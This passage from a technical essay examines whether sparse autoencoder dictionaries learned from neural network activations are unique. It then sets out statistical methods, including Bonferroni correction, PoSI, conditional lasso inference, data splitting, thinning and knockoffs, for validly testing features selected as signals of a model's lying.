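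*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the spark theory to argue that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary if the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, reconstruction error is minimal and the data cover enough combinations. The conclusion follows from these conditions, but the sample sizes above show that a real training run is far from covering enough combinations.

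### The same dictionary with different active concepts

The definition of identifiability that Nelson and colleagues use, which covers the weights as well as the dictionary, can now be written out. If $D$ and $D'$ are the dictionaries from two independent trainings on unlimited data, and $f$ and $f'$ the encoders, it requires that

$$\lVert D - D'\Pi^\top\rVert \le \epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert_2 \le \epsilon_z \ \text{ for almost every } x,$$

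where $\Pi$ reorders the features and may flip their signs. For bounded data some pair of tolerances always exists, so everything depends on how small they are.

Their proof that agreement on the dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement on the weights uses an explicit dictionary, whose simplest case fits in a plane. The directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and two may be active at a time. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. If weights can be negative, any two of these directions can reproduce every point in the plane exactly. Two SAEs could therefore have the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well, while one uses the first two directions and the other uses the last two.

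The example doesn't show that trained SAEs have dictionaries of this kind. All the directions in the example lie in a space with only $k$ dimensions. The alternative encoder is continuous, but a matrix multiplication and a cut-off may not be able to implement it.

A property that excludes such dictionaries is restricted isometry, which Nelson and colleagues take from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It requires that

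$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for all sufficiently sparse $z$, with $\delta$ below one. The left-hand inequality does the work for uniqueness. If two sets of weights both reproduce an activation to within $\epsilon$, their difference is itself a sparse vector that $D$ maps to something no longer than $2\epsilon$. The inequality then limits the length of the difference to $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$, and with an exact fit the two sets of weights must be identical. For two directions with cosine 0.6, $\delta$ is 0.6. In the plane with four directions, some combinations cancel completely, so no $\delta$ below one will do.

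Checking the property means checking every small set of features, and there are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096. The general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method for it. One response is to design the dictionary so that the weights are unique. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) restricts each direction to a few randomly chosen coordinates and proves that the weights are unique if every small set of features touches enough different coordinates and no feature concentrates too heavily on a few of them. Certifying that a dictionary meets these conditions is also NP-hard, and Mendoza-Smith does not claim that the trained models meet them.

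Nelson and colleagues instead weaken the property, requiring approximate restricted isometry only for the features active on at least one of two inputs, and only for pairs of inputs that actually occur. To estimate it with little compute, they take the 80 highest-scoring features for an input (twice the 40 allowed to be active) and divide the sum of squared cosines between different features by 80. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.10. A standard TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, gives 0.18, so features that score highly on the same input overlap more than random directions. The estimate is an average, but $\delta$ depends on the worst combination of features.

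### Which concepts must occur apart

With this property, Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must nearly agree on directions and weights if the active sets are varied enough and the reconstruction error is small. In the proof, each active set spans a flat patch, and a low error forces the patches of the two SAEs to lie close together. Where two patches in one SAE cross along a single direction, the matching patches in the other must cross along nearly the same direction.

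The proof therefore assumes that, for every feature, there are two active sets with only that feature in common. Nelson and colleagues call this sufficient richness. Suppose instead that "question" and "question mark" are active on exactly the same inputs, with strengths that vary separately. The data then determine the plane containing the two directions, but many other pairs of directions in that plane fit just as well. A feature that is active on every input would violate the assumption for all the others, because any two active sets would also share that feature.

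The strengths within each active set must also vary in all $k$ dimensions. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original version of this assumption was too weak. It required a varied batch of inputs with the same active set in one SAE, but the proof needs a batch that also shares an active set in the other SAE. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. The Lean version checks the matching argument and its explicit bounds, but not the step that derives the varied batch from the new assumption.

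The required reconstruction error is very small. The theorem assumes that on every input

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\tfrac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the strengths are. Take activations of length one, 40 active features and the best possible case, with $\delta = 0$ and $\zeta = 1$. The error must then stay below 0.7% of the activation's length. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to a typical error of about 41%. The theorem identifies properties that favour agreement, but it gives no guarantee for an SAE like this one.

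### What a simple encoder can't compute

The theorem also assumes that the encoder can find the right weights. The usual encoder may not be able to, as the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane shows. Every point in the plane has exactly one decomposition into at most two of these directions with non-negative weights. An ideal encoder would therefore give the first direction weight $a$ on both $a d_1 + c\,d_2$ and $a d_1 + c\,d_3$, for any positive $a$ and $c$. A linear score can do this only if it equals 1 on $d_1$ and 0 on both $d_2$ and $d_3$. No linear score can meet these conditions, because the three directions sum to zero, so their scores must also sum to zero rather than 1.

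O'Neill and colleagues (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a simple non-linearity can't match the recovery that compressed sensing shows to be possible. This shortfall, called the amortisation gap, comes from using one fixed formula for all inputs instead of solving each one separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal set of weights every time.

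In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze what an SAE does when the true concepts are known. In their model, the network adds up concepts along overlapping directions, and the SAE has no sparsity penalty and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. They prove that the true directions are an optimal solution when those directions are arranged as opposite pairs or regular polygons. Even with the true directions, the SAE can return the wrong strengths. With the three directions above and true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

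The encoder causes only part of this error. An exact solver would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. In another example from Cui and colleagues, two concepts have opposite directions and strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and a third, perpendicular to both, has strength 0.5. The SAE outputs 0.2, 0 and 0.5. It reconstructs the activation perfectly but ranks the weakest concept first, and a better encoder couldn't fix this.

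Cui and colleagues prove full recovery when concepts become so rare that at most one is active at a time, provided no two directions have a positive cosine. In that limit, with the right dictionary size, the solution is also unique. This may help explain why SAEs sometimes work well, but 64 active features per token is far from that limit. For less sparse concepts, they propose a reweighted training loss that gives less weight to activation dimensions that mix many concepts. They report that this produces more interpretable features, but it does not guarantee recovery.

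### Gains from a modified autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE. They allowed negative weights, so one feature can represent both a concept and its opposite. They added a training penalty on the overlap measure described above. They also replaced the one-step encoder with five steps, each of which adjusts the scores using the features selected in the previous step.

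Each version was trained several times with different seeds, and the features were matched across runs. The table gives the average absolute cosine between matched directions, then the overlap between active sets, which is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data had 4,096 random true directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. DINOv2 is an image model.

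| SAE version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.52 |
| with negative weights | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.52 |
| and overlap penalty | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.59 |
| and five-step encoder | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.36 |

On the synthetic data, the full set of changes gives almost perfect agreement. The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the true weights were positive and negative equally often, and a TopK SAE with 4,096 features can't represent 4,096 concepts whose weights take both signs. The encoder still has a clear effect, because with negative weights allowed, the one-step encoder reached an overlap of 0.49, while a standard greedy solver applied to the same learned dictionaries reached 0.91.

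The result was different on real activations from Pythia-160M. Allowing negative weights raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.63, which means that two runs shared about 31 of 40 active features instead of 23. The five-step encoder then had the lowest reconstruction error of all the versions but the least agreement between runs, so choosing the SAE with the best fit would have meant choosing the least reproducible one. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

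On Pythia-160M, the greedy solver's results also overlapped less with one another than the one-step encoders' did, at 0.40 against 0.63 for the version with negative weights. Some of the encoders' consistency may therefore come from a limitation they share. Greater consistency also did not make the features better at detecting concepts specified in advance, since accuracy was between 90.6% and 90.9% for all four versions.

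### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

Better training can't remove every ambiguity. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight at (1, 0) and 6 a.m. at (0, 1). One SAE might learn these two directions, with negative weights for noon and 6 p.m. Another might learn the directions for 3 a.m. and 9 a.m. Both reproduce every time exactly, and if times are evenly spread, both have the same average sum of absolute weights. A researcher using the second SAE would report a feature for 3 a.m., which the first represents as equal parts of midnight and 6 a.m. More data wouldn't show which pair is right, since every other rotation of the pair fits equally well.

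A larger dictionary might instead have twelve features around the circle, with one active at a time. Each feature would cover two hours, but the boundaries between features could still all shift together by any amount. The richness assumption excludes the two-feature version because both features are active at almost every time of day. The twelve-feature version leaves an error that depends on how much of the circle each feature covers.

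Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that such shapes are common. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, they found smooth curves or surfaces for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved activations from one day's average towards the next, the model's output probabilities changed gradually, which is evidence that the model uses the shape. They say one natural cause of disagreement between runs is that a shape can be divided up in many equivalent ways.

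An SAE can capture a shape by using the same few features everywhere on it, or tile it with features for different regions. Capture is provably possible if the right features exist, reconstruction error is low and the dictionary meets a strict coherence bound. None of the five SAE designs trained on Llama-3.1-8B achieved it. Reconstructing a shape well took many more features than the space containing it has dimensions. For the shape that represents calendar years, most SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

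For the time of day, both SAEs with two features found the same plane, so an analyst can make a reproducible claim about the plane even though the individual directions are arbitrary. Scores based on matching features one by one would miss this agreement. However, it is hard to know which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues could not identify the groups from the cosines between directions. They had some success grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another, but they consider this method unreliable because many features respond to several things.

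### A unique answer and a correct one

Everything so far concerns whether different runs would give the same answer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls this statistical identifiability. With structural identifiability, the answer also matches the process that generated the data. This requires further assumptions about that process.

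Uniqueness is necessary for a reliable method. If two runs on unlimited data return dictionaries that differ by more than order and sign, they can't both be the list of the network's concepts. One might be right by luck, but the researcher couldn't tell which from the fit. Only what the researcher makes a claim about has to be unique, so a claim about a plane requires only that the plane be unique.

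Uniqueness is not enough to show that a dictionary's directions are the network's concepts. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, has a unique answer up to order and sign whenever the variances along those directions differ, but few people would conclude from this alone that its directions are the network's concepts. A sparse dictionary can also be unique and wrong. If a network has separate directions for "lie" and "trick question", but the two are always active together and equally strongly in the training text, every SAE could learn a single direction halfway between them. The assumptions of the near-identifiability theorem are about the learned features, so a dictionary containing the merged feature can satisfy them all.

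To claim that a dictionary has found the true concepts, one needs a reason to think that the network stores them as a sparse sum. Zhou and Klindt (2026) give such a reason for an idealised classifier in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that the probability of each label depends on a weighted sum of the underlying variables, and that the network has reached the lowest possible loss. If the last layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part of the activation that affects the output must be a linear function of those variables. If the variables are also sparse and the true map satisfies the spark condition, their values can be recovered up to order and scale. If the last layer has too few dimensions, the best representation is in general non-linear, and then no dictionary of fixed directions describes it correctly.

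Even in the favourable case, Zhou and Klindt's theorem leaves the rest of the activation unconstrained. That part can contain anything, in any form, without affecting the network's output, but an SAE trained to reconstruct the whole activation has to reconstruct it too. An auditor could therefore find the same five features in every run and discover that suppressing them doesn't change what the model does.

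## What goes wrong when the same data choose a concept and test it

Suppose an auditor has a dictionary of 32,768 features, none of them related to lying. She collects 200 transcripts in which the model lied and 200 in which it told the truth. For each feature she computes a z-score, which is the gap between the two groups' average activations divided by its standard error. The largest of 32,768 independent z-scores is typically about 4.1, and the thirtieth largest is about 3.1. An ordinary one-sided test therefore gives the top feature a p-value of 0.00002 and each of the top thirty a p-value below 0.001. On 400 new transcripts, the top feature's expected z-score is 0, like every other feature's.

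The exact numbers would differ for a real dictionary. Correlations between features lower the maximum somewhat, while rare features can raise it because their averages depend on a few transcripts.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also affects features that do respond to lying. Meir and Drton (2019), in *Tractable Post-Selection Maximum Likelihood Inference for the Lasso*, describe an analyst who estimates an effect only if it is significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is smaller than the cut-off, every estimate she reports is too large. For example, she reports a feature with a true z-score of 1 only when its measured z-score is at least 1.96 in size, so her estimate is at least 1.96 times the true size.

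Neufeld and colleagues simulated how choosing a candidate and estimating its mean from the same data affects confidence intervals. They drew one measurement for each of 100 candidates, with a standard deviation of 1, and computed an ordinary 90% interval around the largest. One candidate had a true mean of 0, 3.5 or 7, and the other 99 had a mean of 0. Across 2,000 simulated datasets, the interval contained the selected candidate's true mean 0.85% of the time when all the means were 0, 78% when the one candidate's mean was 3.5 and 89% when it was 7.

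With no signal, the interval contains zero only if the largest of the 100 measurements is below 1.645, which has probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. With 32,768 candidates, the interval would practically never contain zero.

With a mean of 7, the real candidate wins almost every time. An analyst who chose it before seeing any data would nearly always compute the same interval, so the selection does almost no harm. With more candidates, the signal must be stronger to win as often. A real candidate with a mean of 3.5 beats 99 noise candidates about 80% of the time, but would beat 32,767 only about 25% of the time.

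### Two meanings of 90%

Let $S$ be the feature that the data select, $\theta_S$ its true gap and $C_S$ the interval around the measured gap. An interval has 90% unconditional coverage if

$$\Pr(\theta_S \in C_S) \ge 0.9 ,$$

and 90% conditional coverage if

$$\Pr(\theta_S \in C_S \mid S = k) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every feature } k .$$

The unconditional guarantee requires 90% coverage on average over all the datasets the auditor might have collected, whichever feature the auditor would select from each. The conditional guarantee requires 90% coverage among only the datasets from which the auditor would select feature 812, for example, and likewise for every other feature. If the conditional guarantee holds, so does the unconditional one.

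A second simulation by Neufeld and colleagues shows the difference. One candidate has a mean of 4 and all the others have a mean of 0. They compared ordinary 90% intervals with Bonferroni intervals, which are wide enough that, at least 90% of the time, every candidate's interval contains its true mean.

| Datasets counted | Bonferroni interval | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| all | 98% | 85% |
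| right candidate selected | 100% | 94% |
| wrong candidate selected | 81% | 0% |

These figures imply that the wrong candidate was selected in about 9% of the datasets. The Bonferroni interval contains the true value more often than its nominal rate overall, but less often when the wrong candidate was selected. A noise candidate can be selected only when its measurement is unusually high, and then even a wide interval may exclude its true value of zero.

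Mistaken selections matter most to an auditor because she reports one feature, once, and can't tell whether hers is one of them. If it is, she has the wrong feature and an interval that is too optimistic about it. Neufeld and colleagues give this as their main reason for preferring conditional coverage. Unlike unconditional coverage, it also leads directly to a test of whether the selected feature has any gap. If each interval on a shortlist has conditional coverage of 90%, the expected share of intervals that miss is at most 10%.

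The main argument for unconditional coverage is that requiring conditional coverage can leave almost no power to detect anything. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge this, and that unconditional coverage, though weaker, may then be a more realistic goal. A regulator who reads hundreds of audits might also care more about the error rate across all of them than about the rate for one particular feature. For a single release decision that depends on one feature, the conditional guarantee seems the better fit, if it leaves the auditor enough power.

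### Allowing for every question in advance

The simplest remedy is to correct for everything the auditor could have selected. She sets a cut-off high enough that, if all 32,768 comparisons were pure noise, the chance that at least one would exceed it is at most 5%. The Bonferroni correction puts that cut-off at a z-score of 4.8 instead of 1.96. The noise in the feature she picks can't be larger than the largest noise among all the comparisons, so the (unconditional) guarantee holds however she picked it.

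A feature selected from the data must show a moderately larger gap than one named in advance. With 400 transcripts, the gap must be 0.48 standard deviations (a z-score of 4.8) rather than 0.20. Doubling the dictionary would raise the z-score cut-off by only about 0.1.

The problem is much worse when a researcher puts several features into one regression, because the meaning of each coefficient then depends on which other features are in the model. Berk, Brown and colleagues illustrate this in *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) with buyers of a high-tech gadget. Younger people might buy it less often than older people overall, but more often than older people with the same income. The coefficient of age would then have opposite signs in the models with and without income, and both would be correct.

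The same can happen with features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score for how deceptive a transcript is equals 1.0 times "concealment" minus 0.5 times "secrecy", and that the two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. If the lasso selects only "secrecy", its coefficient is $-0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3$. If it selects both, the coefficient is $-0.5$. One auditor may report that secrecy goes with deception and another may report the opposite, and both may have valid intervals because they are estimating coefficients in different models. A coefficient stays the same in every model only when the features are uncorrelated.

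Berk and colleagues therefore treat each coefficient in each possible model as a separate question. With $p$ candidates there are up to $p\,2^{p-1}$ of them, which is already more than ten million for 20 candidates. Their method, called PoSI, finds the constant $K$ for which

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{M}\max_{j \in M} |t_{j\cdot M}| \le K\Big) \ge 0.95 ,$$

where $t_{j\cdot M}$ is the error in the coefficient of candidate $j$ in model $M$, divided by its standard error. Intervals of plus or minus $K$ standard errors are then valid whatever the selection procedure was, and even if none of the models is correct. The method does assume normal errors of equal variance and an estimate of that variance that is independent of the coefficients.

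With $p$ uncorrelated candidates, $K$ grows only like $\sqrt{2\log p}$, but in bad cases it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$. Berk and colleagues could compute $K$ for up to about 20 candidates. For models that use at most five of 32,768 features, a Bonferroni upper bound on $K$ is about 10, twice the cut-off for comparing features one at a time.

Searching through the models for the most significant coefficient is a natural procedure, and it needs all of this protection. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves more generally that a set of intervals must have simultaneous coverage to be valid after every possible selection from the same data, so no method can offer that guarantee with weaker protection.

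The analyst can shorten the list without a statistical penalty if she doesn't use the response (here, which transcripts are lies) to do it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) first keeps the features with the highest average activation, computed without labels, and then applies knockoffs, a method for limiting false discoveries. For our auditor, screening 32,768 features down to 1,000 would lower the cut-off from 4.8 to about 4.1. This gain is small, and the screening may remove a feature that is active only on rare lies, because its average activation is low.

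### Conditioning on what the lasso selected

When a fixed algorithm makes the selection, we can instead work out exactly which data would have led to the same selection. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2016) does this for lasso regression. In our audit, the response $y$ would hold a deception score for each transcript, and the candidate predictors would be the features' activations. The method assumes that the scores have normal errors with a known variance and that the analyst fixed the penalty $\lambda$ in advance.

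It starts from the lasso's optimality conditions, from which we also derived the irrepresentable condition. Once the selected features and their signs are fixed, each condition is a linear inequality in $y$. Together the inequalities describe a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and any $y$ inside it leads to the same selected features and signs.

The coefficient under study is a weighted sum of the scores, $\eta^\top y$. Lee and colleagues hold fixed the part of $y$ that is independent of this sum. As the sum varies, $y$ then moves along a straight line, which enters the polyhedron when the sum reaches some value $a$ and leaves it at a larger value $b$. Given the selection, the sum therefore has a normal distribution cut off below $a$ and above $b$. If its observed value is $v$ and its standard deviation is $\tau$, the 90% interval contains every mean $\mu$ for which

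$$0.05 \le \frac{\Phi\left(\frac{v-\mu}{\tau}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\tau}\right)}{\Phi\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\tau}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\tau}\right)} \le 0.95 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The same formula works for the feature with the largest z-score, provided the z-scores are independent. In that case $a$ is the runner-up's z-score and $b$ is infinite. With a runner-up at 4.0, the 90% intervals are:

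| Winner's z-score | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 | −25.9 to 4.5 |
| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | 1.8 to 6.6 |
| 8.0 | 6.4 to 9.6 | 6.4 to 9.6 |

A feature that wins clearly needs no correction, but the interval for a feature that wins narrowly is too wide to be useful. When a feature with a very low true mean reaches 4.0, its observed value is nearly always just above 4.0, so an observed 4.1 is compatible with extremely low true means. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average.

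Conditioning on the signs makes the problem worse. Lee and colleagues can avoid this by combining the polyhedra for all $2^m$ sign patterns of the $m$ selected features, but thirty features have more than a billion patterns. Meir and Drton show the effect for a single measurement that an analyst reports only if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If she conditions only on having reported it, the best estimate for a value just above 1.96 is closer to zero than the value itself. If she also conditions on it being positive, the estimate falls towards minus infinity as the value approaches 1.96.

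On real data the correction can be mild. Lee and colleagues applied the lasso to a diabetes dataset, and it selected body mass index, blood pressure and two blood measurements, S3 and S5. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost the same as the ordinary ones, while the PoSI intervals were 1.36 times as wide. S3 was significant in the ordinary analysis but not after either correction. *Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (2026) reports a similar result for a yes-or-no outcome, which is closer to classifying transcripts as lying or honest. In a dataset of 4,601 emails, 19 of 57 characteristics were significant for recognising spam before correction and 13 were significant after it. Three of the six that dropped out were the frequencies of "all", "will" and "email", which most earlier studies don't rank among the best predictors.

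For the prostate cancer data from Tibshirani's paper, Liu, Markovic and Tibshirani (2018), in *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso*, chose the penalty by cross-validation, and the lasso kept seven of the eight predictors. Three of them were highly significant by ordinary least squares. With Lee and colleagues' method, two of those three had 90% intervals that included zero, and the third had a very wide interval.

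Liu and colleagues argue that much of this width is avoidable because it comes partly from letting the selection define the coefficients, not only from selecting the variables. If the analyst decides beforehand to study each variable's coefficient in a regression on all the candidates, she only needs to condition on the selection of that one variable. This gave much shorter intervals. It helps little with 32,768 features and 400 transcripts, because ordinary regression on all the features has no unique solution. For coefficients defined by the selected model, Liu and colleagues let only the strongest selected variables enter the definition, so the analyst conditions on less. They say that without some such restriction, impractically wide intervals are normal when there are more candidates than observations.

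### Why the correction can't be estimated from the data

Leeb and Pötscher (2006) proved in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* that adjusting for an estimate of how selection distorts the results, instead of using these constructions, cannot be reliable in general. Their result applies, for example, to an auditor who resamples her transcripts a thousand times, repeats the ranking each time and uses the spread as a standard error.

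Suppose an auditor reports a feature only when its z-score is above 1.96. If the true z-score is 5, the reported values follow an almost normal distribution around 5, but if it is 1, they cluster just above 1.96. To make the right correction, she has to know which of these cases applies, but a measured z-score has a standard error of 1 however many transcripts she has. More transcripts raise the true z-score of any feature with a real gap, which resolves the ambiguity for that feature, but they also move features with smaller gaps into the ambiguous range.

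Leeb and Pötscher's theorem makes this precise for regression. With enough data, an analyst can accurately estimate the distribution of the post-selection estimate for any fixed set of true coefficients. But at every large sample size, the estimated distribution is wrong by more than a fixed amount for some coefficients, with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. The result covers the usual selection procedures, and no form of resampling avoids this problem. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007) proves the same for the unconditional distribution. Resampling can still show how often a feature is selected, which is the idea behind stability selection.

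The later methods are consistent with this theorem because they never estimate that distribution. PoSI replaces it with a bound that holds for any true coefficients. Lee and colleagues hold enough of the data fixed to know the distribution exactly for each hypothetical value of the coefficient. Meir and Drton also point out that the impossibility results came from work on the true coefficients in a correct model, whereas the newer methods study the coefficients of whichever model the data selected. These coefficients are the same only if the selected model contains every variable that matters. An interval from Lee and colleagues' method can therefore be valid for the coefficient of "secrecy" in a model without "concealment" and still mislead anyone who wants to know what secrecy contributes once concealment is taken into account.

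### Splitting the data and adding noise

Sample splitting, which sets aside part of the transcripts for the test, avoids most of these problems. Ordinary confidence intervals computed on that part have conditional coverage, meaning that they contain the true value at the stated rate given the concepts selected.

Splitting the transcripts in half leaves less data for each step, so intervals are $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as with the full set and selection is less accurate. Consider a feature with a true gap of 0.45 standard deviations. On all 400 transcripts, its expected z-score is 4.5, and it exceeds the universal cut-off of 4.8 about 38% of the time. If she splits the transcripts, it has about a 53% chance of making a shortlist of thirty in the first half. If she then tests it and four others on the second half, with a Bonferroni correction for five tests, it passes about 73% of the time.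 Its overall chance of passing both steps is about 38%, the same as with the universal cut-off.

Splitting the data doesn't make every test valid. Biologists often group cells by their gene activity and then test which genes differ between the groups. Neufeld and colleagues explain that splitting the cells doesn't fix this test, because the held-out cells have no groups yet, and assigning them to groups uses the same measurements as the test. An auditor would make the same mistake if she clustered transcripts by their activations and then tested which features differ between clusters. She avoids the problem if the labels come from another source, such as people who checked whether the model lied. A selected SAE feature also avoids it, because the encoder can compute the feature's activation on any new transcript.

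When there are no separate observations to divide, data thinning splits each measurement in two. Suppose $Y$ is normal with unknown mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. The analyst picks a fraction $\epsilon$, draws normal random noise $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$, and forms

$$Y_{\text{select}} = \epsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_{\text{test}} = (1-\epsilon)Y - \zeta .$$

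The two parts add up to $Y$. Their covariance is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2 - \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2 = 0$, so they are independent, and they contain shares $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ of the information about $\mu$. She can use the first parts to pick the largest of many such measurements, then test it with its second part.

Thinning works only if the assumed distribution is right. Neufeld and colleagues tried it on 1,000 genes in cells of a single type, where no gene should differ between groups. Thinning based on a Poisson distribution still gave p-values that were too small, though better than those of an ordinary test. SAE activations are mostly zero and follow no standard distribution. The auditor would therefore have to thin the average gaps, which are roughly normal, using noise that matches the correlations between features. If she has a few hundred transcripts, splitting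 them is simpler.

Splitting and thinning both discard any information in the selection part beyond the selection itself. Data carving recovers that information by selecting on part of the data and then testing on all the data, conditional on the selection. Randomised selection works the same way but selects on a noisy copy of the data. Even a little noise makes the intervals much shorter than those from Lee and colleagues' method, because the noise blurs the boundary between selecting and not selecting. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues with regression trees, which divide data into groups step by step, randomised selection gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning for the same quality of selection. However, someone has to derive the conditional distribution for each new selection rule, and two analysts with the same data can select different things because their noise differs.

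Carving is also useful when new data arrive after the selection. Panigrahi, Taylor and Weinstein (2016) say in *Pliable Methods for Post-Selection Inference Under Convex Constraints* that the original method of Lee and colleagues can't easily combine the new data with the old. They propose a Bayesian version that can, but its answers are approximate.

### When a person browsed the features

The auditor who chose five "concealment" features from her top thirty didn't use a fixed rule. With different transcripts, she would have read different passages, and nobody can specify what she would have chosen.

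This rules out Lee and colleagues' method, carving and randomised selection, since all of them need an exact description of the selection. Berk and colleagues designed PoSI for such informal choices, and they suspect that applied researchers look at their data more than they report in published articles. PoSI also covers a lasso with a tuned penalty, as *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) notes. So the auditor may browse all 400 transcripts as long as her final claim is one of the 32,768 comparisons on the original list and its z-score is above 4.8. But browsing tends to change the claim. She might decide to use the average activation instead of the highest, add the five features together, or leave out transcripts in which the lie was a joke. Each such option multiplies the number of comparisons on the list, and she would also have to include the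 options she would have tried if the data had been different.

Splitting the data avoids this problem because the analyst can use the first part however she likes. It is usually the practical option for features that people choose by reading examples.

### Three separate samples

An SAE study also learns its dictionary from data, so in the cleanest design the auditor trains the SAE on one body of text, chooses features on a second set of transcripts and tests them on a third.

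For a test of lying against honesty, the least important separation is between the dictionary's training text and the test transcripts. If the labels played no part in the SAE's training, the auditor can shuffle the labels of the test transcripts many times and compare the real gap with the shuffled ones. This test is valid even if the SAE trained on those same transcripts, but not if someone added transcripts to the training text because they were lies and then tested on them. Separate text is still necessary for any claim about how well the dictionary reconstructs new activations, and because unlabelled text is plentiful, there is little reason not to keep it separate.

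The auditor uses the second sample for every step that involves looking at labels, including the final choice of five features. If she trains SAEs on six layers and keeps the one that separates lies best, or tries several dictionary sizes or seeds, she makes those comparisons on this sample too. She then writes down the features, how she will summarise their activations, the direction of each expected gap and the test she will run.

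She should split the transcripts into samples that are independent of each other. If 400 transcripts come from 40 scenarios with ten conversations each, all ten from one scenario have to go into the same sample. Otherwise a feature that responds to a detail of one scenario can pass the test because that detail appears in both samples.

The third sample can be larger than the second, and she can collect it afterwards, when she has only five features to compute. After correcting for five tests, she has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.48 standard deviations with 100 lying and 100 honest test transcripts, or a gap of 0.22 with 500 of each.

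The test sample gives a valid test only once. If the five features fail and she tests another five on the same sample, the test transcripts have started to influence the selection. An auditor who tests twenty unrelated shortlists this way, each with a 5% chance of passing falsely, has a 64% chance that at least one will.

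## Tests with error control applied to selected concepts

The cut-off of 4.8 protects the auditor against even one false feature among 32,768. If she only wants a list of a hundred features for closer study, she may accept a few false ones in order to miss fewer real ones. Let $V$ be the number of false features on a shortlist $S$. Statisticians usually limit $V$ in one of two ways:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(|S|,1)}\right] \le q, \qquad k\text{-FWER} = \Pr(V \ge k) \le \alpha .$$

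The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of features on the list that are false. The $k$-familywise error rate ($k$-FWER) is the probability that the list contains $k$ or more false features. The 4.8 cut-off controls this rate for $k=1$.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the best-known method for limiting the FDR. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ candidates and keeps the $r$ smallest, for the largest $r$ at which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $rq/m$. With a target of $q = 10\%$, if 100 of the auditor's 32,768 features pass, each needs a z-score of only about 3.6. The guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense, and nobody can be sure that the p-values of SAE features meet this condition.

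Which features count as false depends on the null hypothesis, and the studies that apply these guarantees to concepts test quite different ones.

### Fake copies of SAE features

Knockoffs limit the FDR without p-values. For every feature, the analyst generates a fake copy without looking at the labels. The copies must imitate the features so well that exchanging any of them with their originals leaves the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged. The analyst then fits one model that predicts the label from all the features and copies together, and compares the weight of each feature, $b_j$, with the weight of its copy, $\tilde b_j$:

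$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j| .$$

If a feature adds no information about the label to what the other features provide, it is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$, written $n_-(t)$, therefore estimates how many of the $n_+(t)$ features with $W_j \ge t$ are false. The analyst keeps every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

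$$1 + n_-(t) \le q \, n_+(t) .$$

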